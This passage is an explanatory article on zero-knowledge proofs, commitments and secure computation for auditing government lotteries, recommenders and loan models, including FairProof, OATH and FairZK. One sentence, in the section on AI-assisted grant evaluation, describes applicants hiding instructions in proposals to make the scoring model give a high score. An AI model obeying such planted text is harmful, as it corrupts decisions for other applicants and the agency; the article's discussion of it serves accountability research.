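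Some applicants suspect that the US government favors certain people in the visa lottery. This suspicion can endanger winners, because people at home may treat a visa as evidence that the winner secretly worked with American agencies. The draw therefore has to convince even people who never applied that it is fair. In the 2012 lottery, the State Department first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

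Publishing everything would not have solved either problem. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would have produced different winners. Applicants also don't want the public to know that they applied. The department could publish anonymous record numbers instead of names and draw from those, but then it could assign the winning numbers to its favorites after the draw.

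### The redesigned lottery

In the redesign, the department publishes a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, long before it makes any decision. Everyone can read the same entry, so the department can't easily show different commitments to different applicants. An official who knew who had applied could write a rule that suited a friend, but the department publishes the commitment before anyone applies.

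The department also publishes a commitment to all the data in the applications. Somebody then draws a random number, called the seed, by a method the department doesn't control. The software uses the seed to put the applicants in order. The department announces the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software produced them from the committed applications.

In its general form, the protocol uses three commitments for each decision: A to the rule, B to the input and C to the outcome. The organization proves that it knows a rule f behind A, an input x behind B and an outcome y behind C such that

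y = f(x, s)

where s is the seed, if the rule uses one. Two people who want to know whether the same rule decided their cases only have to check that A is the same string in both proofs. In a lottery, whether one person wins also depends on who else applied, so x has to include the whole list of applications.

With only a commitment, the department could still cheat by publishing a meaningless string that it could never open, or by losing the file when a court asked for it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the worst about the missing contents, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence. The proof provides better protection because the department can't produce one without a valid opening.

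The article warns that the methods can be inefficient for some applications and that lawmakers should weigh the burden of the accountability they demand. A lottery is one of the easier cases because it mostly generates random numbers and sorts a list.

### Where the random numbers come from

The department must not be able to choose the random numbers, because then it would be choosing the winners. It must not be able to predict them either, because an official who knew which position on the list would win could put a friend's application there. An employee of the association that ran Hot Lotto, an American state lottery, did something similar. He installed software on the computer that made the drawings and used what he learned from it to buy winning tickets.

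An official who cannot choose or predict the numbers could still rerun the program until a favored applicant wins. If that applicant has a 1% chance in each draw, this takes 100 runs on average, and 459 runs give a 99% chance of success. Getting three particular people to win in the same draw takes about a million runs. Kroll and colleagues point out that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes within minutes, while a machine that tumbles numbered balls produces a few results an hour.

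The seed prevents this by making the draw repeatable. The program calculates every random number from the seed s, using a cryptographic function H whose outputs look random but are always the same for the same seed. For example, it could give each applicant the number H(s, application) and rank the applicants from lowest to highest. Once everybody knows s and the department has committed to the software and the applications, only one result is possible, so rerunning the program produces the same winners.

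The seed now has to come from somewhere that people trust, and every source has weaknesses. Officials could load the dice or freeze some of the ping-pong balls so they can feel which ones to pick. A draw can also be unfair by accident, as in 1969, when the lottery for the US military draft favored some birth months although nobody had tampered with it. The US standards agency NIST publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because NIST once standardized a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely hidden a backdoor.

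Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources. Suppose the seed is a single digit. The department commits to 7, a public draw produces Q, and the seed is the last digit of 7 + Q. If the draw is fair, every seed from 0 to 9 is equally likely, whatever number the department chose. If the draw is rigged, the people who rigged it still can't determine the seed without knowing the department's number. The department must commit before the draw, because if it could wait until the draw had produced a 5, and wanted the seed to be 1, it would choose 6.

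The department keeps a small advantage because it learns the seed before anyone else. If it dislikes the result, it could claim to have lost its secret number and ask for a new draw, which would raise a favorite's chance from 1% to about 2%. But unlike a rerun on a private computer, the second draw would be public, and the department would have to explain it.

Applicants could also contribute to the seed, either by writing a PIN on the form or through their mouse movements as they fill it in. This gives suspicious applicants a reason to trust the draw, since one unpredictable contribution makes the whole seed unpredictable. This works only if nobody can contribute after seeing the other contributions. If the department could add one last application with a PIN of its choice, it could influence the seed, so it's safer to hold a public draw after the department has committed to the full list.

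The department could also exploit the order in which it processes applications. Suppose the program assigned the first random number to the first application, the second to the second, and so on. An official who knew the seed could work out which position would win and move a friend's application there. Kroll and colleagues suggest committing to the order before anyone draws the seed. Calculating each applicant's number from the application itself, as in the example above, also prevents this, because an application's position then makes no difference.

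### What applicants and courts can check

Applicants can check the published proof without anyone's permission, using a computer to confirm that it is valid, refers to the software commitment in the *Federal Register*, and uses the seed from the public draw. If the department gives applicants the keys that open the commitments to their own data, they can also confirm that it entered their applications correctly. These checks don't reveal the software or anyone else's application.

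A court or inspector can also order the department to open the commitments, if necessary under rules that keep the contents confidential. The inspector can then run the software with the recorded seed and compare the results. Only someone who has seen the code can judge whether it does what the law requires, because the proofs will be valid even if the code misapplies the formula for regional quotas and produces wrong results. This judgment is relatively simple for the lottery, because Congress set the rules in a public statute.

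Neither the proof nor the seed shows that all the applications are real. Kroll and colleagues admit that the department could insert fake entries and give any visas they won to people of its choice. If a million people applied for 50,000 visas and the department added 10,000 fake applications, about 495 visas would go to the fake entries. Each real applicant's chance would fall only from 5% to 4.95%, which no applicant would notice. The article points to research on secure voting, where officials have to show that they haven't added any ballots, but doesn't work out a solution for the lottery.

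### A consistent rule can still be a bad one

A department that gave visas only to people whose names began with A could satisfy all four conditions. Kroll and colleagues present procedural regularity as one principle among several and acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee good policy. But they regard it as a precondition for the rest, since there is little point in testing whether a rule is fair if nobody can tell whether the decisions followed it.

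The same tools can prove some facts about the rule itself. For example, a lender's software could calculate an applicant's credit score twice, once for each gender, and prove that the results matched. This would rule out only the crudest form of discrimination. A model that ignores gender can still give women lower scores for short job tenure, if women in its data more often left jobs to have children. Kroll and colleagues also note that taking gender or race into account can sometimes make outcomes fairer. They leave policymakers to decide which properties an organization should have to prove.

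A second objection is that declined applicants learn that everyone faced the same rule, but not what the rule was, so they can't argue that it was wrong. Kroll and colleagues reply that a court can examine the rule later and be sure that it is seeing the original. This is an advantage, because an organization could otherwise hand over a cleaned-up version, but it helps only applicants who can persuade a court to examine the rule. In a talk with the same title as the article, *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll acknowledged that overseers rarely review actual decisions because investigations are expensive. He argued that they should have reliable evidence when they do, and that this suits the way law works. Legislators often leave laws vague, and people settle what they mean in later disputes.

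Machine learning is harder to fit into the scheme. The article says that its methods can't directly verify a learned rule, because no designer wrote it, and recommends that policymakers specify properties that the system must have. This is less of a problem for a model that no longer changes, because an organization can commit to the learned weights just as it would to a program. Everyone can then know that the organization used the same rule for every case, even if nobody can explain the rule.

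Models that keep learning are a more serious problem. If a lender's model updates itself after every application, each applicant faces a slightly different rule. The lender could commit to every version and prove that a fixed training method produced each one from the last. Applicants would then know that the lender had not adjusted the model by hand between their cases. But only the training method would be the same for every applicant, so two people with identical finances could still get different decisions on different days.

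### From the lottery to secret courts and grant applications

A later paper, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, describes a system for recording government access to encrypted data when even the rules for granting access may be secret. The system combines a blockchain with commitments and short zero-knowledge proofs, so that the public can verify that the records comply with the rules without seeing either. It also prevents officials from backdating a record to make an improper request look authorized.

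*AUDIT* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system for secret court processes. The courts would produce joint statistics using multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. The courts could also control how much information they release by adjusting how specific their zero-knowledge proofs are. This partly answers the objection about secret rules, although the level of detail would be set by the court system rather than the people affected.

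*The Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), a law journal article, explains the underlying mathematics through examples with boxes and colored graphs. It also covers secrets split between several parties, a complication the visa lottery mostly avoids because one department holds all the files.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a proposal from April 2026, would let funding agencies use AI to help assess grant proposals and would use remote attestation to make the assessments auditable. It calls zero-knowledge proofs mathematically stronger but notes that the time and memory they need still depend heavily on the model's architecture and the length of the text. Grant proposals also create a risk that the lottery's simple forms did not. Applicants write the text that the model reads, and one could hide instructions telling it to give a high score.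 A proof that the agency used the same model for every proposal would still be valid even if an applicant did this.

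## A certified recommender checked by secure two-party computation

Users of a health service may want advice from a model whose owner never sees their data. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends diets or exercise based on personal data. A regulator checks that the model doesn't make harmful recommendations and signs the provider's commitment to it. Anyone with the regulator's public key can verify the signature, but users also need to know that the provider applies this model to their own data. Safety and fairness requirements often make a model less accurate, so the provider may be tempted to switch models after getting the signature.

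A zero-knowledge proof of inference would show that each answer came from the committed model, but the provider would have to see the user's data to produce the proof. If users ran the model on their own devices instead, the provider would have to reveal the model to them. Secure two-party computation keeps the user's data secret from the provider and the model secret from the user.

### Computing on data that neither side reveals

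*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) introduces secure computation with Andrew Yao's 1982 problem, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. They could each whisper a figure to a trusted friend, who would announce only the answer. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) describes secure computation as an imaginary third party that takes both inputs and returns only the agreed outputs. In reality, the two computers achieve the same effect by exchanging messages.

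Programmers first turn the calculation into a circuit of simple gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two input bits differ, and an AND gate outputs 1 if both are 1. In one common method, the parties split every secret bit x into two shares such that x = x₁ ⊕ x₂, where ⊕ means XOR. Each party holds one share, which looks random and reveals nothing about x by itself. To XOR two secret bits, each party XORs its own shares. An AND gate takes more work:

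x AND y = x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂

The two middle terms combine one party's share with the other's, so the computers have to communicate. For this reason, researchers usually measure the work in a secure computation by counting its AND gates. Agrawal and colleagues used a different method, called garbled circuits, but AND gates take the most work there too.

The protocol guarantees that the output follows from the inputs, but it doesn't check the inputs. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, nothing stops a millionaire from lying about their wealth. Similarly, the provider can feed in a model that the regulator has never seen. The user can't detect the substitution because they receive only the advice.

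### Hashing the model inside the computation

Kilbertus and colleagues proposed hashing the model inside the secure computation. When the regulator certifies a model, it receives the model's hash but never sees the weights. If a user later challenges a decision, such as a refused mortgage, the provider and the regulator run another secure computation. It checks whether the provider has supplied the certified model and whether that model would have made the same decision. This saves resources because checks run only when somebody complains. But a user who gets slightly worse diet advice has little reason to complain.

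In Segal and colleagues' design, the regulator signs the model's Merkle root together with the fairness standard that the model passed. The secure computation then gives the user each prediction with the root of the model that produced it, and the user's software checks that the regulator signed this root. To switch models, the provider would have to forge a signature or find a collision in the hash function.

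Hashing requires many operations inside a secure computation. Segal and colleagues counted 24 AND gates per bit for the core of the SHA-3 hash function, which a Merkle tree doubles to 48. They estimated that running the model takes about 191 AND gates per bit of its weights (185 for multiplication and 6 for addition), so hashing would add about 25%. They acknowledged that faster methods of running the model would raise this percentage.

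Later measurements were much worse. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) found that hashing a model with 3.9 million weights took more than 30 hours for a single prediction when the computers communicated over a simulated long-distance network.

### One changed weight

A provider could avoid most of this work if checking a sample of the weights were enough. Agrawal and colleagues tested how much damage a small change can do. They trained models under a fairness constraint to predict credit risk, parole violations and income, then tried changing each weight in turn and kept the single change that increased accuracy the most.

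The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by a fairness score in brackets. A positive score means the model gave members of a disadvantaged group better predictions, on average, than it gave members of a privileged group with the same true outcome.

| Task | Constrained model | Same model, one weight changed | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 62.7% (0.359) | 64.3% (0.122) | 69.3% (−0.341) |
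| Parole violations | 55.9% (0.369) | 65.0% (0.073) | 67.6% (−0.181) |
| Income | 75.8% (0.261) | 78.8% (0.111) | 80.4% (−0.270) |

Agrawal and colleagues call the changed models unfair because their standard requires the score to stay above a chosen minimum. By the more common standard, under which the score should be close to zero, the changed models are fairer than the originals. The results are therefore better evidence that changing one weight can alter a model's behavior than that it can make a fair model unfair. Still, a provider that changed one weight would escape a check of a random 1% of the weights 99 times out of 100, so a reliable check has to depend on all the weights.

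### How the indexed hash works

An ordinary hash has to withstand a provider that knows exactly what the check will calculate. If the user secretly picks one of many possible checks, each of them can be much simpler, as long as a changed model fails a large share of them. Agrawal and colleagues call such a family of checks an indexed hash function. In their main version, it works like this:

1. The provider splits the model into blocks of up to 1,024 bits.
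2. A public random number generator turns each index on a public list into a mask as long as a block. The provider XORs the mask with each block, combines neighboring bits in pairs with AND, and XORs the results. This leaves one digest bit per block.
3. The provider hashes the index, a secret random number and all the digest bits with SHA-3. It does this for every index and signs the list of hashes, which serves as the commitment.
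4. When users ask for a recommendation, their software picks an index at random and keeps it secret from the provider.
5. The secure computation returns the recommendation and the hash, at that index, of the model the provider actually supplied. The user's software compares this hash with the entry on the list.

To see why this catches a swap, suppose the certified model contains the two-bit block 11 and the substitute contains 10.

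| Mask | Digest of 11 | Digest of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

The digests differ for two of the four masks, so a user who picks a mask at random has a 1/2 chance of noticing. The same is true of any two different blocks of any even length, if the list covers every possible mask.

Blocks of 1,024 bits have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible masks, far too many to hash. A shorter list still works, but the catch rate falls to 1/2 − ε. For blocks of b bits, with the researchers' safety margin, the list needs

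(b + 41) / (2ε²)

indices. In their experiments ε was 1/8, so a full-length block needed 34,080 indices and the catch rate was 3/8. Raising it to 49% would take more than 5 million indices.

The provider could also cheat when it makes the list, by calculating some entries from the certified model and others from the substitute. The guaranteed catch rate then falls to 3/16. A regulator that is allowed to see the model can prevent this by recomputing the list before signing it.

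With a catch rate of p, the chance of escaping k independent checks is (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Catch rate | 1 check | 5 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the limit) | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 3/8 (honest list) | 62.5% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 3/16 (dishonest list) | 81% | 35% | 13% |

Only checks on the substitute model's answers can reveal the swap. A provider that swaps the model for every user will soon be caught, but a swap for a single question from one user will probably go undetected.

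Users could check several indices in the same computation, and each would add about half an AND gate per bit. At a catch rate of 3/8, they would need 59 indices, or about 30 AND gates per bit, to push the chance of escape below one in a trillion. The more efficient form of SHA-3 needs about 35, so most of the reduction in gates comes from accepting a substantial chance of failure. Agrawal and colleagues also describe a way to combine the checks that takes less computation in theory, but they don't expect it to help with million-bit inputs.

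### What it costs

Agrawal and colleagues report that, for a model of about a billion bits, a check with one index was 60 times faster than hashing with SHA-3 and needed 36 times less communication, though the SHA-3 figures at that size are extrapolated. At 4 million bits, where they ran both methods, the check took 2.7 seconds and sent 141 megabytes, compared with 133 seconds and 4,805 megabytes for SHA-3. They also proved that an indexed hash with a short output can't use many fewer AND gates than theirs does.

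The provider has to calculate the list only once. The paper reports that this takes less than 15 minutes for a million-bit input, and the list takes up about 1 megabyte. But a million bits can hold only about 31,000 weights at 32 bits each. The first three rows below use the paper's measurements, and the last scales them up to a 140-gigabyte language model.

| Model | Time per check | Data sent per check | Time to commit |
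|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 weights | 2.7 seconds | 141 MB | 5 minutes |
| 2.1 million weights | 39 seconds | 2.2 GB | 37 minutes |
| 34 million weights | 10 minutes | 34 GB | 6 hours |
| 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 7 days | 35 TB | 257 days |

The provider can calculate the hashes in parallel, so 128 processors would cut the last commitment to about two days. The check would still take a week per answer, plus the time to run the model. A diet recommender with 2 million weights is more realistic, although the researchers' two computers had a very fast connection. At 100 megabits per second, a home user would need about three minutes just to transfer the data.

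### A public proof of cheating

Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, from malicious parties, who may do anything. The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation also describes covert adversaries, who may break the rules but try not to get caught. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi introduced *publicly verifiable covert security* for this case. It gives the victim a known chance of catching a cheat, along with evidence that anyone can check.

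In the recommender's case, the evidence is two contradictory statements that the provider signed. For example, if the user picked index 17, the commitment gives one hash for that index and the signed result of the computation gives another. The user can't frame an honest provider without forging its signature.

The computation mixes the result with another random number, so the provider signs without learning which index the user chose. This prevents a dishonest provider from refusing to sign only when the hashes don't match. If the provider refuses, the user rejects the recommendation but can't prove cheating, because a lost connection would look the same.

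Breaking off the protocol is a bigger problem if the provider also receives an output, such as a price to charge. The provider could supply a different model, collect its output and then stop without risk. Agrawal and colleagues suggest withholding the provider's output until the user has finished the check. For audits, Lycklama and colleagues require the protocol to identify whoever breaks it off, because otherwise a company could block an audit without consequences.

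A proof of cheating deters a provider only if the provider has enough to lose. Suppose it gains G from a swap that nobody notices and loses L if a user catches it, which happens with probability p. The swap is profitable on average if (1 − p)G > pL. With p = 3/8, L must be at least 5/3 of G to make the swap unprofitable. An established health company would probably lose far more than that. A service that reappears under a new name every few months might lose almost nothing, even though the evidence against it is equally strong. Fines or a lost license could deter such a provider, but only if the regulator can find the people behind it.

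### Replacing the hash with a polynomial

For providers with little to lose, users need a check that almost never fails. Arc, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, treats a model's weights w₁ to w_d as the coefficients of a polynomial:

g(B) = w₁B + w₂B² + … + w_dBᵈ

The provider commits to a polynomial g in advance. During the secure computation, the parties draw a random number β and evaluate the polynomial of the model the provider supplied at β. The evaluation takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers, which each party can do with its own shares. The provider must then prove that g has the same value at β. An added random number keeps that value from revealing anything about the weights.

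Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than d points. Since Arc draws β from more than 10⁷⁵ numbers, a substitute has practically no chance of passing. In tests on models with up to 85 million weights, the check added from a few seconds to a few minutes to each prediction. These tests used three computers, which allows faster protocols than two, so the times aren't directly comparable with those of Agrawal and colleagues. The tested version relies on pairings, as Groth16 does, so anyone who could break pairing-based cryptography might be able to forge its proofs.

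### Two certified models

Neither the indexed hash nor Arc prevents a split view. If models A and B both pass the regulator's test, the provider can show A's signed commitment to some users and B's to others, unless the regulator publishes a single current commitment for each service. Secure computation limits how the provider can choose who gets B. The provider can't target people with a certain illness if that information is only in their encrypted data, but it can still target particular accounts.

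## FairProof: one committed model and a fairness certificate for each customer

A health service can advise people without seeing their data, but a bank expects to read a loan application. Its customers want to know whether the bank judged them by the same model as everyone else, and whether that model treats them fairly. Yadav and colleagues made model uniformity a goal of their system, FairProof, which gives each customer evidence on both points while keeping the model secret.

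The bank holds a classifier f. A customer submits an application x* and receives the decision y = f(x*), a number ε that measures how fair the model is at x*, and a zero-knowledge proof that y and ε both follow from the committed weights. The customer needs no auditor or test data. FairProof works only for fully connected networks with ReLU activations, in which each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

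### What the certificate means

The number ε measures local individual fairness. It means that f(x) = f(x*) for every application x within distance ε of x*. FairProof uses ordinary straight-line distance and leaves out sensitive features. It gives the customer a lower bound on the largest ε for which this holds, so the true value may be higher.

Suppose a bank looks at an applicant's income, debts and whether they are a foreign worker, which is the sensitive feature. It approves foreign workers if their income minus their debts is at least $34,000, and everyone else if it is at least $30,000. An applicant earns $45,000 and owes $10,000, a difference of $35,000. If income and debts are plotted on two axes, the nearest point where the decision changes for foreign workers is $1,000/√2 away, or about $710. For everyone else, it is $5,000/√2 away, or about $3,540. The certificate is the smaller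 distance, and anyone whose income and debts are within that distance of this applicant's gets a loan whether or not they are a foreign worker.

### Searching for the nearest boundary

A ReLU network with thousands of units divides the space of possible applications into regions with flat walls, rather than using a simple cut-off like this bank's. Each region corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive units, and within it the network behaves like a simple weighted sum. Some of the walls are also decision boundaries, where approval turns into refusal.

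To find the nearest decision boundary, FairProof adapts an existing algorithm called GeoCert:

1. Fix the sensitive feature at one of its values and find the region that contains the applicant.
2. Calculate the distance from the applicant to each wall of that region and put the walls in a list.
3. Take the nearest wall off the list. If the decision changes there, stop and record the distance.
4. Otherwise, go through the wall into the neighboring region, add its walls to the list and return to step 3.

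The search runs once for each value of the sensitive feature, and the smallest recorded distance becomes the certificate.

Proving the exact distance to a wall takes a lot of computation, because the nearest point may lie on one of the wall's edges. FairProof instead measures the distance to the infinite plane that contains the wall. For a plane aᵀx = b, this distance is |b − aᵀx*| / ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a, and calculating it takes only simple arithmetic. In two dimensions, suppose the applicant is at (0, 0) and the wall runs from (3, 4) to (3, 6). The wall is 5 units away, but the line that contains it is only 3 units away. FairProof would use 3. This method can understate the model's fairness but never overstates it.

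### Committing once and proving every decision

Before deployment, the bank commits to its model's weights. It also calculates a sample point inside every region and on every wall to speed up later proofs. The number of regions can double with each additional unit, so this preparation is feasible only for small networks.

The bank then creates a new proof for every application. Repeating the whole search inside a zero-knowledge proof would take too much computing, so the bank proves only the facts that make its result correct. It shows that the search started in the right region, that each distance is correct, that each new region borders the previous one, that the search always took the nearest wall, and that the decision changes at the final wall and at none before it. Some of these facts are easy to check because, for example, neighboring regions differ in the state of exactly one unit.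 The bank also proves that it reported the smallest distance and that the committed weights produce the decision.

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three standard datasets. Adult (income) and Default Credit (missed payments) use gender as the sensitive feature, while German Credit (loan applications) uses foreign worker status. All the networks had two tiny hidden layers. The table gives averages over 100 applications for each network.

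| Dataset and units per hidden layer | Time per certificate | One-time preparation | Walls examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (2, 4) | 1.2 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 13 |
| German Credit (4, 2) | 4.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 40 |
| Default Credit (2, 4) | 2.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 25 |
| Default Credit (4, 2) | 3.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 28 |
| Adult (4, 2) | 3.9 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 41 |
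| Adult (8, 2) | 3.9 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 38 |

The paper's headline figures, 1.17 minutes and 43.5 kilobytes per certificate, come from the fastest of these networks. Customers can check a proof within seconds. A bank that takes a day to decide on a loan can wait five minutes for the computation, but few banks would use a network with six hidden units.

The proof reveals how many walls the search examined for each value of the sensitive feature, and the customer also knows the network's architecture. Neither would help a competitor much, but the certificate could help more because it gives the distance to the decision boundary. If a bank used a weighted sum of 20 features and ignored the sensitive one, a competitor could work out its cut-off rule from 21 well-chosen applications. A network with many regions would take more applications, but a bank that wants to keep its model secret should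 still limit how many certificates one customer can request.

### What the paper leaves out about the commitment

The uniformity guarantee depends on the commitment, which Yadav and colleagues assume rather than build. They note that other researchers have studied commitments widely, and they leave implementation outside the scope of their work. For the commitment, their algorithm specifies only that the bank releases it publicly.

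That instruction doesn't specify where the bank should publish the string or who should compare copies of it, so FairProof doesn't prevent a split view.

The paper doesn't cover model updates either. A bank that retrains its model needs a new commitment and new sample points for every region, but FairProof doesn't require the bank to announce the change or keep the old commitment visible.

FairProof's proof has better coverage. It proves the final decision, not just a score, and the application is part of the public statement, so the bank can't secretly move the cut-off or add a risk flag for some customers.

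### One model can treat people differently

Even a perfect guarantee that every customer gets the same committed model would not ensure equal treatment, because one model can contain different rules for different people. It could decline everyone in three postcodes, or only the person with a certain account number, and every proof would still be valid.

Removing race and gender from the data doesn't solve this. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *FAIRZK* that bias can still enter through features that correlate with the sensitive ones. For example, postcode correlates with ethnicity where people of different ethnic groups live in different districts.

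FairProof's certificate closes part of the gap. In the example, the bank would decline an applicant whose income exceeds their debts by $32,000 if they were a foreign worker, and approve them otherwise. The fairness condition fails even at distance zero, so the bank should not be able to produce a valid certificate, and the customer would know something was wrong.

The procedure printed in the paper omits a step that this protection needs. It searches for the nearest boundary among foreign workers and among everyone else, then takes the smaller distance, but it never checks that the applicant would get the same decision in both groups. For the applicant at $32,000, both distances are about $1,410. The bank could therefore issue a certificate for $1,410 even though changing the sensitive feature alone reverses the decision. The paper's security definition rules out such a certificate, so the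 omission is probably an oversight. The bank could fix it by proving the decision for each value of the sensitive feature and showing that the decisions all match. This would take little computation compared with the search.

With that repair, a certificate would rule out the crudest discrimination near the applicant, but its size is hard to interpret. Suppose a second bank ignores foreign worker status and uses a cut-off of $30,000 for everyone. An applicant at $30,100 would get a certificate of only about $70, because a slightly poorer person would be declined. The first bank, which does discriminate, gave its applicant at $35,000 a certificate ten times as large. A bank that declined everybody would be perfectly fair by this measure, because it would have no decision boundary.

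Yadav and colleagues found that ε was higher for models they expected to be fairer. They trained those models with stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small and had been linked to fairness in earlier research. But weight decay also makes a model respond more smoothly to every feature, which could move the decision boundary away from people for reasons unrelated to gender or nationality.

The certificate gives weaker protection against discrimination based on features that the bank hasn't listed as sensitive. FairProof rescales each feature so that its standard deviation is 1. If half of the customers live in the north of a city and half in the south, two people who differ only in that respect are 2 units apart, so a certificate of 0.5 would not cover them. If only 1% of customers live in a certain district, its residents are about 10 units from otherwise identical people elsewhere.

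The bank could list the postcode as sensitive, but FairProof would then have to search once for every combination of sensitive values. The fastest network needed 1.17 minutes for two searches. At that rate, two genders and 1,000 postcodes would require 2,000 searches and almost 20 hours per customer. Some differences between postcodes may also be legitimate, for example if a house in one district is worth more as security. Somebody still has to decide which features may affect a loan, because the commitment and the proof don't determine that.

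### Proving that an explanation is genuine

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to explanations. An applicant who knows which features affected a decision could object to an improper one. Banks have a reason to manipulate explanations, because an applicant could use an honest one as evidence of discrimination in court. A bank that keeps its model secret could make the decision with one model and explain it with another.

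ExpProof uses a popular explanation method called LIME, which generates random variations of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's answers for similar applications. Variations closer to the real application count for more in the fit. The weights in the sum are the explanation. If the postcode has a large negative weight, it probably hurt the application.

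The bank commits to the model's weights, as in FairProof. It can also commit to the settings of the explanation method or publish them, so it can't choose settings for each customer that make a discriminatory decision look harmless. For every application, it then proves that it computed the explanation from the committed model with those settings. The proof only checks that the result is the best fit, which takes less work than repeating the fitting.

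On small neural networks, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proofs were no larger than 13 kilobytes. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues also tried simpler versions of LIME and found no large difference in how well the explanations imitated the model.

A correctly computed explanation can still mislead. LIME's variations are artificial, and some combine features in ways that no real application would. A bank could train a single model that uses the postcode for realistic applications and ignores it for unrealistic ones. The explanation would then be based largely on unrealistic applications and could hide the use of the postcode. The bank could still commit to this model and prove that it computed every explanation correctly.

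### Fairness across groups

FairProof and ExpProof require a proof for every customer while the customer waits. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, moved the expensive part to a later audit. They also changed the definition of fairness. In its simplest form, their system OATH requires the approval rates of two groups, a and b, to be close:

|Pr(approved | a) − Pr(approved | b)| ≤ θ

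where θ is a limit that everyone knows. OATH works in three phases.

First, the bank commits to its model, to a separate cut-off for each group, and to a dataset. It proves to an auditor that the model with these cut-offs meets the limit on that dataset. The bank chooses the data, so this proof alone is weak evidence that the model is fair.

Next, when the bank answers a customer, the two of them sign the application and the decision, and the customer sends the auditor a hash of both. This takes about a quarter of a second. The customer doesn't learn which model made the decision.

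In the audit, the bank commits to all the recorded applications and decisions and proves that the two groups' approval rates were close enough. The auditor then randomly samples cases from each group. For each sampled case, the bank proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash. Franzese and colleagues suggest sampling 7,600 cases, 3,800 from each group, even if the bank has answered a million customers.

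To change the measured gap between the groups by an amount δ, the bank must falsify at least a share δ/2 of the cases in one group. If the auditor samples ν cases from each group, the chance of catching the bank is therefore at least

1 − (1 − δ/2)^ν

With ν = 3,800, a bank that hid one percentage point of the gap would have about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection.

This calculation protects the group statistics much better than it protects a single customer. Suppose each group has half a million members, and the bank uses a different model for a few chosen people, giving them decisions the committed model would not have made.

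| Wrong decisions among a million | Chance that the audit misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 92.7% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

OATH also assumes that the bank doesn't invent customers and that the bank, the auditor and the customers don't collude. A bank that could create fake applicants could use them to balance its approval rates.

A model certified under OATH can deliberately treat two people differently when only their group differs. Suppose it requires a score of 600 from group a and 580 from group b to bring their approval rates together. If two people who differ only in their group both score 590, the one in group b is approved and the one in group a is denied. The model could still pass OATH's test, but under FairProof's definition it is unfair to both of them. A model that ignores group membership may meet FairProof's definition but fail OATH's test if the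 groups have different incomes. A bank often can't meet both standards, but it can commit to a single model under either one.

The audit makes larger models practical. On a network with 130 parameters, customers waited 0.23 seconds, compared with almost four minutes for FairProof. Franzese and colleagues estimated that auditing a network with 42.5 million parameters would take about 115 days of computing for a million customers, or about 10 seconds each. Proving every decision separately would take 17 years.

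### Scoring the weights without running the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues built FairZK, which proves fairness without running the model. The bank commits to the model's weights and proves a fairness score that depends only on those weights and on population statistics, which might come from a census. If no public statistics exist, the owner of a private dataset can commit to the data and prove the statistics.

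For a model that applies the S-shaped sigmoid function to a weighted sum, with weights w, the score is

¼ |⟨w, d⟩| + ½ ⟨|w|, m⟩

where d lists the differences between the two groups' average features, m lists the furthest that anyone's features lie from their group's average, and ⟨·,·⟩ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The score is an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average outputs. For deeper networks, a similar calculation carries the limit from one layer to the next.

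Zhang and colleagues proved the score of a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. They estimate this is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

The scores are too loose to guarantee fairness. The gap between two groups can't exceed 1, but every score in the paper's experiments was above 1. One network trained on German Credit had an actual gap of 0.087 and a score of 2,022. Among models of the same kind on the same dataset, fairer ones got lower scores. Across datasets, a fairer model can get a higher score. A German Credit network with a gap of 0.014 scored 301, while a network for predicting repeat offenses with a gap of 0.249 scored 173. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for the size of the network or comparing them with those of public models.

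A dishonest bank could also manipulate the score. Suppose it approves everyone whose output is at least 0.5, meaning their weighted sum is zero or more. Dividing all the weights by 100 would leave every decision unchanged but divide the score by 100. In the paper's first example on the Adult data, this would reduce the score from 10.32 to 0.10, while the gap in decisions would stay at 0.19. The proof would still be valid, because the limit applies to average outputs, not approval rates.

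FairZK also leaves it to other systems to prove which model made an individual decision. Its proof shows that the committed model has a certain fairness score. Customers would still need a proof of inference to know that this model decided their case, and that takes far longer for a large model.

### Larger networks in 2026

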